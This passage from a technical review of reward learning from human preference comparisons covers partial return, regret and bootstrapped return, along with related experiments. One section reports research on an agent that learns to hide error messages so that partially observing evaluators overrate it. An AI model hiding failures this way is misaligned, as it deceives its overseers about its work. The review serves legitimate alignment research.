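Marklund and Van Roy tested it on a five-by-five grid with a reward of 1 in the top right corner and 0 elsewhere. One simulated person knew that the walls were solid. The other thought the grid wrapped round, and so gave high values to all the corners. Both compared pairs of short random walks that ended in different squares. The algorithm recovered the rewards from either person's choices with a typical error of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, after about 15,000 comparisons, which is a lot of data for 25 rewards and 25 values. The result shows that false beliefs need not spoil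 the inferred reward, but the simulated people followed the model exactly, so it doesn't show that real people judge segments this way.

Learning was slower when the researchers multiplied one person's V by 2, 4 or 8. If V adds 8 more to one segment than to the other, an extra reward of 1 in that segment raises its probability of being chosen only from 0.9997 to 0.9999. If both segments end in the same state, V cancels out, and the same extra reward raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.73. Using only pairs with the same final state sped up learning, especially when V was large.

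### Telling reward from expected reward

Whether the method separates goals from beliefs depends on which segments people compare. The proof assumes they compare every sequence of states and actions, including sequences that the environment doesn't allow. For instance, they would compare steps from all over the grid that end in the same square.

Real segments may not be enough to identify the reward. Suppose people in the treasure example compare only single steps. A segment that enters the first square also ends there, so the reward for the step and the value of the square always appear as a sum. For the person who thinks the row wraps round, the reward and the value are both −1, and the sum is −2. A reward of 4 and a value of −6 fit the comparisons equally well, but a robot that learned those numbers would push against the wall forever, like the robot that assumed regret.

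Two-step segments solve this problem because the robot can enter the first square and leave again, so the score includes the reward for entering the square but not the value of being there. Random transitions can also help, because the same action may then lead to states with different values.

If people never make mistakes, the robot also needs long segments to learn the sizes of rewards. In the earlier gamble, the prize was worth 11 or 9, a loss was worth −10 and the safe action was worth 0. Fifty wins and fifty losses add up to 50 if the prize is 11 and −50 if it is 9, so the robot can learn which prize is right from whether a person prefers that sequence to a hundred safe steps. The proof uses long mixtures like this in place of stated odds, but few people could judge them reliably.

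The model also assumes that the person's expectations depend only on the final state. But someone may expect less of a robot that stumbled on its way to a square than of one that walked there smoothly. V then no longer cancels when two segments end in the same square, and the robot may learn that stumbling is bad in itself. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending the model to cover people who revise their beliefs as they watch.

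### Whose future does the person imagine?

In the earlier example, a robot one step from the charger took five more steps to get there. Someone who imagines optimal behaviour expects a return of −1 from that point, and someone who imagines this robot behaving as usual expects −5. Marklund and Van Roy allow either expectation, provided the person imagines the same policy for every segment. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* argues that people extend a segment towards its likely outcome, and so may prefer a segment with no reward yet.

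Under *SP3O*'s assumption that people extrapolate from the policy they are watching, the score of a segment of L steps is

r₁ + γ·r₂ + … + γᴸ⁻²·r_(L−1) + γᴸ⁻¹·(Q(s_L, a_L) + ξ)

Q is the action value of the last step under that policy, and ξ is the person's error in estimating it. The paper places this model between partial return and regret because it includes future reward but does not assume optimal future behavior.

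The formula also implies that longer segments reduce the weight of the person's error. With γ = 0.99, the weight is 0.96 in a 5-step segment and 0.61 in a 50-step one. But longer segments allow fewer comparisons in the same viewing time. In a simulated running task, the best length grew with the viewing budget. The simulated judge estimated the future from the rewards the robot went on to collect, so the experiment didn't test whether people can extrapolate. *SP3O* trains a policy directly, without learning V separately, so a consistent error in people's expectations would affect the policy.

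### Beliefs about what the robot can do

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the optimal advantage in the regret model with the advantage under the policy that the person expects the robot to have after training. In the paper's example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but a person who recommends it to a clumsy driver may cause a crash.

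They also say that people should ideally hold a belief that leads to the best policy the robot can learn from the available comparisons. If the robot can learn and carry out any policy, and gets unlimited error-free comparisons, people should assume optimal behaviour. Otherwise, a more modest belief may work better.

If a person's estimate of one action value differs from the ideal by δ, Dandekar and colleagues prove that

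performance loss ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

The mistake changes the robot's choice only if the better action is better by less than δ, so the robot loses at most δ on each visit to that state. The factor 1/(1 − γ) covers the worst case, in which the robot never leaves the state. With δ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the total loss is at most 10. If the robot spends only 2% of its discounted time there, the bound tightens to 0.2.

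The proof assumes error-free comparisons of single steps and a robot that stores a separate choice for each state. It also assumes that the ideal belief is accurate about the action values of the best achievable policy. The stated definition of the ideal doesn't guarantee that accuracy, because a belief can produce the right preferences without being accurate.

Dandekar and colleagues then simulated a robot on a seven-by-seven grid with two cliff squares. The robot sometimes acted at random, and a simulated person compared its trajectories while assuming a certain level of randomness. The table gives the robot's average return after training.

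| Randomness the person assumed | Robot 0% random | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best result for three of the four robots. For the robot that was 10% random, assuming perfection worked better. Assuming perfection lowered the results of the two clumsiest robots by 0.4 and 1.1, because they learned to walk too close to the cliffs. Underrating the perfect robot lowered its result by at least 4.4, so in this grid underrating a robot did more harm than overrating one.

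They also tested whether such beliefs affect real people's choices. One group watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. Each person then compared 15 pairs of clips in which both cars drove legally, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. After attention checks and balancing, each group had 46 people. The analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence. In those answers, people who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the third.

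The crash video may have changed what people wanted as well as what they believed, since seeing a crash can make people value caution more. People who had seen the video wrote more negatively about the car's abilities, which supports the explanation based on beliefs but doesn't rule out a change in what they wanted.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing people representative recordings of the current robot before asking for their preferences. The bootstrapped return model suggests that if the robot can separate the reward from the person's beliefs, it can also plan with an accurate model of its own clumsiness and avoid the cliff even when the person overrates its skill. This wasn't possible in the grid experiment, which trained a policy directly from the comparisons.

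### When the person sees only part of what happened

People can also be wrong about the segment itself. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies people who see only part of what a system did, such as a log of its actions. They form a belief about which trajectories could have produced what they saw, and judge by the average return under that belief. In the terms of reward-rational implicit choice, this belief is the grounding function.

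One of their examples is a software agent that can hide error messages while installing a program. The numbers below are added for illustration. A successful installation is worth 6, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −5 and no attempt 0. Half of all attempts succeed. An empty log could mean a hidden failure or no attempt, and the person judging thinks a hidden failure is 10% likely. They therefore score it at 0.1 · (−5) + 0.9 · 0 = −0.5.

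A learner that assumes the person saw everything values a hidden failure at −0.5, compared with −4 for a visible one. It therefore learns to hide errors, which gives an average true return of 0.5, whereas leaving them visible would give 1. The learner would avoid this mistake only if the person thought a hidden failure was more than 80% likely.

In general, such a learner is rewarded for how good its behaviour looks. Lang and colleagues prove that if this leads it away from the truly best policies, it must show *deceptive inflation*, *overjustification* or both. In deceptive inflation, the person overestimates the agent's performance more than they would under the best policy. In overjustification, the agent gives up true return so that the person underestimates its performance less. For example, an agent might fill the log with details the person doesn't want, because they would otherwise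 suspect it of doing nothing. The theorem applies when each state always produces the same observation.

A learner that knows the person's beliefs exactly can correct for them, but some uncertainty about the reward may remain. For example, a successful installation looks the same to the person whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the person's choices reveal only the average value of these two outcomes. A reward function that strongly favours suppressing errors can still fit those choices. Lang and colleagues tested four simulated cases in which a learner that assumed the person saw everything chose badly. A learner with the correct model of the person's beliefs found the best policy in three of them. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck, because the comparisons did not determine which policy was best.

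They also prove that when no such uncertainty remains, a small enough error in the model of the person's beliefs causes only a proportionally small error in the inferred returns.

### Approximate models of belief

Nobody could write down the probability a person assigns to every possible trajectory, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot has grasped a ball. In an early experiment, people watching a video sometimes thought a robot hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A learner that modeled this mistaken belief could attribute their approval to grasping the ball rather than to the hand's position.

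Feedback reveals the value of each feature only if the person's beliefs vary enough. Suppose someone always believes that well-explained code works and that badly explained code doesn't. Their ratings reveal the combined value of working and being well explained, but not the value of each one separately. Their rating of one badly explained program that they can see working would separate the two. Lang and Forré prove that the returns can be recovered if the features of every possible trajectory are a weighted sum of the sets of features the person believes are present, one set for each available observation.

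The learner can do without the person's exact list of features if it has a model whose features translate linearly into the person's, in a way that fits the person's beliefs, and whose own feature beliefs vary enough. Lang and Forré propose building such a model from the internal representations of large pretrained models, but leave this to future experiments.

Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study errors in the learner's own beliefs. Their learner can't observe the true state, so it estimates the state using a learned model of the environment. Errors in that model distort the state estimates and therefore the inferred reward. One term in the resulting bound shrinks as people make more comparisons, while another depends on the accuracy of the environment model, which more comparisons don't improve.

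The bound requires an environment in which at most a fraction α of any error in the estimated state carries over to the next step, with α below 1. Accumulated error is then at most twice the error added at each step if α is 0.5, and ten times if it is 0.9. The condition fails on the board of nine squares, where moves are deterministic, so the theorem gives no guarantee there.

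## What people's comparisons have been found to track

Partial return, regret and bootstrapped return often favour different clips, so experiments can test which best predicts people's choices. In the main test with human participants, Knox and colleagues asked people to compare short journeys by a delivery van.

### The delivery task

The van moves around a ten-by-ten grid. Each step subtracts 1 from the score on a plain road and 2 on brick. A square can also contain a coin, which adds 1, or a roadblock, which subtracts 1. The task ends when the van reaches its destination, which adds 50, or hits a sheep, which subtracts 50. All actions have deterministic outcomes.

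The researchers could not observe a person's true reward function, so they taught participants one. In the instructions, they gave the rewards as sums of money and told participants to earn as much as possible. Participants practised on simple maps and then drove the van twice on the map used for the comparisons. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, most three steps long, and could answer "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". The researchers excluded the "can't tell" answers from the analysis.

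The researchers recruited 143 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and kept data from 50. They removed 58 people who scored poorly on a test of the rules and 35 others who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 1,812 comparisons.

### How well each statistic fits

Knox and colleagues compared how well partial return and regret described people's answers. They gave each model the true reward, fitted only its scale (which plays the role of β), and measured cross-entropy loss on held-out comparisons. Regret described the answers better, with a loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing.

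These differences are modest for any single answer. A loss of 0.62 corresponds to giving every answer a probability of 0.54, and a loss of 0.57 to a probability of about 0.56. Part of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because an answer of "same" gives either model a loss of at least 0.69. Over 1,812 answers, regret's advantage adds up to a great deal of evidence, though less than if the answers were independent, since each person gave about 36 of them. Allowing for a fixed share of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, improved neither model.

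In a separate test, the researchers checked whether people consider anything beyond the reward collected in the segment. They looked at pairs in which one van earned exactly 1 less than the other, and separately at pairs in which it earned exactly 2 less. Partial return makes the same prediction for every pair within each group. But people preferred the lower-earning van more often when its prospects had improved more relative to the other van's, measured by the state value at the end of the segment minus the state value at the start. The rank correlation was at least 0.3 in both groups (p < 0.0001). This is stronger evidence against partial return than the difference in loss, because no rescaling of the reward could produce the pattern.

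### What a deterministic task can separate

The result doesn't show that people judge by regret in particular. Every action in the delivery task has only one possible outcome, so people would give the same answers whether they judged the quality of decisions or how things turned out, and we can't tell from the delivery data which they did. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes the two forms of regret as covering both kinds of judgement.

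The data can separate regret from bootstrapped return, but only in part. Write R for a segment's partial return, s for its starting state and e for its final state. The gap that decides a comparison under the regret model is

regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁) = (R₁ − R₂) + (V\*(e₁) − V\*(e₂)) − (V\*(s₁) − V\*(s₂))

Under Marklund and Van Roy's model, the gap is

bootstrapped(σ₁) − bootstrapped(σ₂) = (R₁ − R₂) + (V(e₁) − V(e₂))

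If people estimate future reward correctly, V equals V\* and the two gaps differ only by the values of the starting states, so the models can disagree only when the segments start in different places. On the board of nine squares, suppose one segment goes from the centre to the charger and another from the starting corner to the centre. Neither wastes a step, so both have a regret of 0 and the regret model predicts an even split. Their bootstrapped returns are −2 and −4, so the bootstrapped-return model predicts that 88% of people will prefer the segment that reaches the charger.

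Knox and colleagues included pairs with different starting states and fitted a model with a separate weight for each of the three quantities. The weights in the table are scaled so that partial return has a weight of 1.

| | Value of the start | Partial return | Value of the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return model | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return with correct values | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Regret model | −1 | 1 | 1 |
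| Fitted to people's answers | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

People gave the end of the segment almost exactly the weight that regret and bootstrapped return both predict. They gave the start about half the weight that regret predicts, midway between the two models. In the example on the board, a weight of −0.5 on the start implies that 73% of people would prefer the segment that reaches the charger. The fitted model had a loss of 0.55, so it improved on regret by about half as much as regret improved on partial return.

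Several things could produce an average like this. Everyone may give the start half weight, or some people may judge by regret while others look only at where the van ends up. People may also misjudge the state values. A van can't get far in three steps, so the values of its start and end are closely related, and a mistake in estimating one could look like an effect of the other.

The comparison between the models also works only because the researchers knew the reward. If the reward were unknown, a bootstrapped return model could use the optimal advantages as its rewards and set V to 0 everywhere. It would make the same predictions as the regret model for every pair, so no set of human comparisons could distinguish the two models.

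### Rewards learned from small and large samples

Knox and colleagues then hid the true reward and tried to recover it from people's answers. They randomly divided the 1,812 comparisons into equal parts, learned a reward from each part and measured how well a van would do if it followed that reward. With parts of about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than partial return did. With parts of about 180 or more, both always did, and the average score was almost always a little higher with regret. The difference was statistically significant for every size they tested except the smallest (p = 0.076). They did not test the largest samples because those left too few parts to compare.

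They also tested the learned rewards on 100 new maps with the same true reward. The regret model did better than the partial return model at some sample sizes and about equally well at others. The difference was clearest with samples of about 90 and 360 comparisons, where the partial return model fell short of near-optimal driving roughly twice as often.

A closer fit to people's answers did not guarantee a better reward. The model with three fitted weights described the answers best, but the regret model led to near-optimal driving at least as often at every sample size. Regret also matched or beat a model that adds the optimal value of the final state to partial return. That model is the same as bootstrapped return when a person's expectations are correct, so this comparison is the study's closest test of bootstrapped return on people. It doesn't cover people with mistaken expectations,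 the case that motivates bootstrapped return.

### How much weight the delivery data can bear

Some features of the design put the regret model at a disadvantage. The researchers chose a task where bad driving is easy to spot but the best route is hard to find, so participants could not always recognise optimal behaviour, as the regret model assumes they can. They also collected a second round of comparisons only to help the partial return model, which had done worse than random driving on the first round. The two models' similar results with large samples therefore depend on the researchers having noticed this problem and chosen extra clips that fixed it.

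Other features of the study may have favoured the regret model. The first round deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree, so the difference in loss could be smaller for ordinary clips. Telling people to make as much money as possible encourages them to think about the whole journey. The exclusions removed 65% of participants, and those who remained were probably better than most at working out where a route would lead. However, both models predict that people will avoid the sheep, so filtering on that did not directly select people who agreed with the regret model.

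The practice sessions may also have influenced people. In a later experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed participants the van's "opportunity cost", which is its regret, during practice. They say they taught the task by the same procedure as in the original experiment. If the original participants also saw this figure, they had practised thinking about regret before they compared any clips.

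The study's main limitation is that it used one small grid and the researchers supplied the goal. People who bring their own goals to an unfamiliar robot may find future reward much harder to estimate.

### Changing how people judge

Instead of looking for the model that best describes people, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's judgements fit a chosen model. Their study, which they revised in April 2026, includes five experiments aimed at three statistics: partial return, regret and the change in expected return, which counts luck as well as decisions. They changed what people saw, what they had learned or what the question asked:

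- *Showing the statistic.* People saw each segment's partial return or regret beside the clip, with no instruction to use it. A real system could not do this, because calculating either number requires the reward that the system is trying to learn.
- *Training.* People learned to calculate one statistic, practised with corrections and then chose the path with the higher number. One version tested them on the delivery task. Another trained them on that task and tested them on a spaceship task with different rewards.
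- *Changing the question.* The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which was meant to encourage partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which was meant to encourage regret. Another version added tunnels with random exits, and one group there answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to encourage judgements by the change in expected return.

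The table shows how often people's answers matched those of someone who followed the target statistic without error. The last column compares the rewards learned from each group's answers with those learned from the control group's answers, using the target model for both.

| What changed | Target | People (changed / control) | Match in control | Match after change | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
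| Statistic shown | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Statistic shown | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, new task | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Training, new task | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| Question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
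| Question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |
| Question, random tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | Better |
| Question, random tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

Showing people a statistic moved their answers towards it, and so did training people in it when they were tested on the same task. Training in partial return also carried over to the spaceship task, but training in regret did not. The researchers suspect fatigue, because people trained in regret found it harder to concentrate and rated themselves as worse at calculating the statistic. The control group's answers also matched regret 73% of the time without training, which left less room for improvement.

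Changing the question had a clear effect only for partial return. In the tunnel experiment, neither question moved people's answers significantly towards the model it targeted. Asking people which path they would prefer to start with made their answers significantly more probable under the regret model, which was not the question's purpose.

Training in partial return produced worse rewards even though people followed the assumed model more closely. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a weakness of partial return, under which adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the predicted preference unless one clip ends early. Their clips came mostly from random driving, and few ended early enough to determine the constant. When they added 50 artificial comparisons in which one van reached its destination early, the learned rewards improved at every sample size. A person can therefore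 follow the assumed model well and still provide data that leads a robot to learn the wrong reward.

The evidence for the smaller effects is weak. The significance tests treat each comparison as a separate observation, although in most of the experiments 9 or 10 people per group supplied about 50 comparisons each. With so few people, one unusual participant can shift a result. The researchers judged the learned rewards by looking at performance curves, without statistical tests of the differences. In two of the regret experiments, the rewards improved although agreement with the regret model did not, so something else may have caused the improvement.

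The researchers excluded many participants here too. In the training experiment on the delivery task, they removed and replaced 9 of 19 people in the control group, 9 of 19 in the partial return group and only 1 of 11 in the regret group. In the first question experiment, they removed 33 of 60. They lost the records of the people they excluded from the experiment that showed the statistic, so that number is unknown.

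### A fact about people or about the interface?

The control groups suggest that people asked a neutral question still tend to judge by regret, even though ten people learned to judge by partial return in one session. Three of these groups, with 29 people in all, practised with only the van's "score so far" on display, which is its partial return. They were then asked which path they preferred, and their answers matched regret 13 to 15 percentage points more often than they matched partial return. This makes it unlikely that the original result came only from displaying opportunity cost during practice.

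These groups also come closest to replicating the delivery study, although the same researchers were involved. The control group in the experiment that showed participants the statistic probably adds nothing new, because its data appear to be largely the same as the original study's. It had 42 people in a first round and 8 in a second, and the second round supplied 375 comparisons. The original study also kept 50 people, and 375 of its 1,812 comparisons came from its second round.

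The results from the 29 people support a narrower conclusion than the word "regret" suggests. Both clips in each pair started in the same state, so regret and bootstrapped return with correct values made identical predictions. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people in regret, they taught them to calculate the "biggest possible final score", which is the partial return plus the best return still available. The training experiments therefore show that people can learn to consider the return available after a clip ends, but not that they can learn to subtract the value of its starting state.

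The tunnel experiment is the only one of these that could show whether people were judging decisions or luck. Its control group's comparisons matched the change in expected return 67.8% of the time and regret 65.9% of the time. With ten people, a gap of two percentage points is no reason to favour either measure.

People seem to look ahead by default, and an interface can strengthen or weaken this tendency. A feedback model that fits people's answers to one question may therefore fail when a designer rewords the question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues draw a similar lesson from language model research, where people sometimes changed their answers because they believed the answers would train a system. They regard collecting preferences as a kind of survey design.

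Training people to follow a rule need not change what they want. A diving judge can apply the official scoring rules without coming to enjoy different dives, and a robot that knows the rules can still work backwards from the scores. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intend their training to change only how people express the reward function, not the function itself. They argue that their participants did not simply learn the reward better, because that should have improved the fit of both models, but each group's answers fitted its own target model best.

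But the experiments could not detect a change in what people wanted, because the researchers had assigned them a goal. People trained in partial return also agreed less with the rule they were taught. On a scale from 1 (never agreed) to 7 (always agreed), they rated their agreement at 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for people trained in regret. Someone who half disagrees with a rule may return to their own judgement, and the robot would then misread those answers. Training in regret carries a different risk outside the laboratory, because correcting people during practice requires an agreed best route. On a task where people's goals differ, the trainer would be teaching a goal along with the arithmetic. Using a separate practice task, as the spaceship experiment did, avoids this, but in that experiment training in regret had no effect on people's answers.

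Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing people representative recordings of a robot. They distinguish this from manipulation, such as hiding the robot's failures so that people's answers move towards what the designer prefers. The same distinction could apply to a displayed statistic, which informs people only if it is accurate.

A designer could also deliberately collect both kinds of judgement, since a robot would learn more from the two together than from either alone. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that people who judge a lottery by its outcomes reveal that winning is better than losing, while people who judge the decisions reveal that buying a ticket is a mistake.

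### Driving videos and memorable moments

Evidence from outside grid worlds is less direct. In the driving study by Dandekar and colleagues, people who had watched a video of a car crashing chose cautious clips more often than people who had watched it drive well. Neither partial return nor regret measured against perfect driving predicts that difference, unless the video changed what people wanted.

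If we picked one person at random from each of these groups, the one who had seen the crash would have the more cautious average about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Unlike the tests of training and questions, this analysis used one average per person, so each person counted only once. It included 138 of the 259 people recruited and did not compare how well the rival statistics fitted the answers.

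In Christiano and colleagues' driving game, the people who favoured progress towards overtaking also seem to have looked beyond the reward in the clip. This evidence comes from different researchers, but they observed it in passing and did not test it.

*Preference Transformer* (2023) argues against giving every moment in a clip the same weight when adding up rewards, because psychologists have found that people are especially sensitive to remarkable moments. Its model multiplies each step's reward by a weight before summing. The reward at a step can also depend on everything that has happened in the clip so far, so a stumble might count for more after a smooth run. A neural network learns both the weights and the rewards.

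Suppose one ten-step clip earns 1 at every step except for a frightening swerve worth −5, and another earns 0.3 at every step. The totals are 4 and 3, so the clip with the swerve has the higher partial return. If people give the swerve three times the weight of other steps, its clip's total falls to 9 − 15 = −6, and they will almost always prefer the second clip.

In practice this account can be hard to distinguish from regret, because a frightening moment often involves a poor decision too. It would help to have a clip in which something bad happens even though the driver acted optimally throughout. The regret would be 0, but people who remember the worst moment would still mark the clip down. The delivery task has no such clips, since nothing in it happens by chance. The model is also so flexible that a good fit would not prove the psychology behind it. A learned reward that depends on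 the clip so far could track how the van's prospects change, and people who look ahead would then appear to be reacting to memorable moments.

The direct comparisons of partial return and regret on human answers described here all come from overlapping teams of researchers. W. Bradley Knox is an author of the delivery study, the experiments on influencing people and the driving study. All the direct comparisons also used small grids with rewards that the researchers had taught participants. Robot videos would be a harder test, because people would have to supply their own goals and estimate what the robot would do next.

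## What is learned when the wrong statistic is assumed

People seem to look ahead when they compare clips, but most systems that learn from these comparisons assume that people judge by partial return. The assumption is convenient, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that much research already builds on it. The practical question is what such a system learns from people who judge by something else.

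Marklund and Van Roy consider every pairing of the three statistics. They assume unlimited comparisons and ask whether the learned reward matches the person's preferences. For people who judge by regret, Marklund and Van Roy also assume that the robot knows how the environment works.

| People judge by | Robot assumes partial return | Robot assumes regret | Robot assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
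| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret | Only if the person's beliefs about the environment are correct | Only if the person's beliefs are correct | Only if the person's beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

"No" means the robot may still do well, but without a guarantee. For example, a robot that confuses regret with bootstrapped return does no worse when the two predict the same choices. "Yes" is also conditional, since even a correct assumption of partial return leaves a constant undetermined when all the segments are equally long.

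The last column looks best because a bootstrapped return model can reproduce both of the others by setting the person's value estimate V to 0. To reproduce regret, it also takes the optimal advantages as rewards, and these depend on the person's beliefs. In the row of nine squares with a treasure at the right, someone who thinks the row wraps round gives a step left from the first square an advantage of 0. A robot that takes these advantages as its rewards can push against the wall forever for a total reward of 0, while walking to the treasure would give it a total of −7. The bootstrapped return model therefore protects against false beliefs only if people don't judge by regret.

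When people judge clips by bootstrapped return and the robot assumes they use partial return, the reward it learns depends on which clips people compare. Suppose action A earns 0 and action B earns 0.5, but the state each one leads to is random. In one pair of clips, A leads to a state the person values at 1 and B to one valued at −1. The bootstrapped returns are 1 and −0.5, so the person prefers A with probability 0.82. If the data contain enough pairs like this, the robot infers that A earns more than B.

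### Partial return read as regret

Marklund and Van Roy illustrate this mistake with a robot that is in either a good state or a bad one, and can stay or move to the other. In the good state, staying earns slightly less than moving, say a reward of −0.1 compared with 0. In the bad state, both actions earn −1. The best policy is to stay in the good state, losing 0.1 per step.

Suppose people compare the two actions in each state by partial return. They slightly prefer moving out of the good state because they ignore what comes next. A robot that assumes regret treats this preference as already accounting for the future, so it infers that moving is the best action. It goes to the bad state, where it assigns both actions equal value. If it breaks the tie at random, it loses 0.67 per step on average.

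In the paper's version, people also compare steps that start in different states, and the robot still learns to prefer moving. A direct calculation with these numbers gives a milder error, because the best-fitting advantages make staying and moving equally good in the good state, so the robot would be indifferent between them.

### Regret read as partial return

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* examines the opposite mistake, in which people judge segments by regret but the robot assumes they judge by partial return. The robot looks for a number for each step such that the sums over segments predict people's choices. Because a segment's regret is the negative of its summed optimal advantages, the robot learns those advantages and treats them as rewards.

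If it learns them exactly, its best behaviour doesn't change. In every state the best action has an advantage of 0 and no action has more. The robot's total can therefore never exceed 0, and it can get exactly 0 by always taking a best action. Every state has a value of 0 under the learned reward, so the value of an action is

Q(s, a) = A\*(s, a) + γ · 0 = A\*(s, a)

The learned reward and the true reward therefore have the same optimal actions, which are those with an advantage of 0.

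The discount factor γ that the robot plans with no longer matters, because it multiplies 0. In the earlier choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 three steps later, suppose the person's own γ is 0.9. Taking the 1 then has an advantage of −0.46 and waiting has an advantage of 0, so a robot that plans with γ = 0.5 still waits, as the person wants. If it had learned the true rewards, it would have valued waiting at 0.25 and taken the 1.

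Using advantages as the reward also speeds up reinforcement learning. Advantages are a form of potential shaping that uses the optimal state values, so each step's reward already shows whether the action was good. In 100 simulated grids, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, learned faster from advantages than from the true reward, whether the advantages were exact or estimated from 100,000 error-free comparisons. However, a robot that has the advantages doesn't need reinforcement learning, since it can take the action with the highest advantage in each state. This did better than every version that used Q-learning.

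### Loops with the wrong total

In practice the robot's estimates contain errors, so the best action in a state may have a learned advantage of 0.2 or −0.1 instead of 0. These errors usually don't matter if the robot picks the action with the highest learned advantage in each state, but they add up if it treats the advantages as rewards. Comparisons of equally long segments can't correct an error that is the same for every step.

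On the board of nine squares, a step into the edge has an optimal advantage of −1 and leaves the robot in place. If every learned number is 1.5 too high, that step earns 0.5, and the robot can collect it forever instead of going to the charger. If every number is only 0.5 too high, the step earns −0.5 and every other loop also loses reward, so the robot goes to the charger. A robot that picks the action with the highest number in each state reaches the charger in both cases.

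The paper uses this to predict whether a robot will finish a deterministic task with no discounting. The prediction depends on the loop, meaning a segment that starts and ends in the same state, with the highest total learned reward. If that total is positive, the robot can collect unlimited reward by repeating the loop, so it never finishes the task. If the total is negative, continuing forever would lower its reward without limit, so the robot finishes. A positive total is therefore harmful in a task that should end, and a negative total is harmful in a task that should continue.

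*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* reports a test of the prediction on 90 grids of 3 to 10 squares. The best policy was to finish in 60 of them and to keep going forever in the other 30. Simulated people who judged by regret made 10, 100 or 1,000 comparisons of one-step or two-step segments, with or without noise. In all but 75 of the 1,080 runs, choosing actions to maximize the sum of learned advantages worked exactly as well as choosing the action with the highest one. The better method was the predicted one in 73 of those 75 runs, and both methods were near-optimal in the other two.

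The winner is reversed in each case in the paper's summary of the prediction, which contradicts the paper's explanation and is presumably a mistake. The researchers arrived at the prediction by studying 90 small grids, apparently the same ones used in the runs, so the runs don't test it independently. The reasoning is convincing without the runs, but it applies only once the robot has learned its numbers. The researchers have not worked out what makes the best loop positive or negative, so a designer can't tell in advance which way the bias will go.

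### Adding steps after the task ends

The remedy, which also helps with partial return, is to include segments that finish early and pad them with steps worth 0. In the earlier example, one robot reaches the charger on its first step while another walks for all three steps. If the second also walks towards the charger, both have a regret of 0, so people split evenly. This even split lets the learner rule out any constant error c, because such an error would make the two sums c and 3c.

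For people who judge by regret, the 0 needs no assumption about how they value the time after the task, because a robot that has finished can no longer make a mistake.

In 30 random grids, robots that added up the learned advantages did poorly without these segments and much better with them. The segments made little difference to robots that picked the highest advantage. The segments also moved the highest advantage in each state closer to 0, though not all the way, so some bias remained.

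A designer could instead subtract each state's highest learned number from all the numbers in that state. In the 90 small grids, this removed every difference between the two methods. The researchers advise against it because it can change the goal if people actually judge by partial return. On the board, for example, it would erase the penalty for each step.

"Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward" concludes that mistaking advantage for reward is "typically not ruinous" once the learner can handle tasks of varying length, and suggests that this may explain why methods that assume partial return succeed. It also warns against trusting the assumption, because an arbitrary bias for or against finishing is common even with the added steps.

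### Means mistaken for goals

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, reach a much worse result for people who judge by bootstrapped return. In their example, someone chooses vegetables over ice cream for their health. An assistant that attributes the choice to taste will cook more vegetables, when it could have looked for a healthier ice cream.

Their main example has three states: a common state, a means and a goal. The robot can stay or move.

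| State | If the robot stays | If the robot moves | True reward | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Remains there | Reaches the means with probability 1/15, otherwise remains | 0 | 0 |
| Means | Remains there | Reaches the goal | −1 | 16.76 |
| Goal | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state | 20 | 18.88 |

The task never ends, and the person wants the highest average reward per step. The best policy is to always move. A full round then takes 17 steps on average, 15 of them in the common state. It earns 20 − 1 = 19, or 1.12 per step. The worst policy is to go to the means and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

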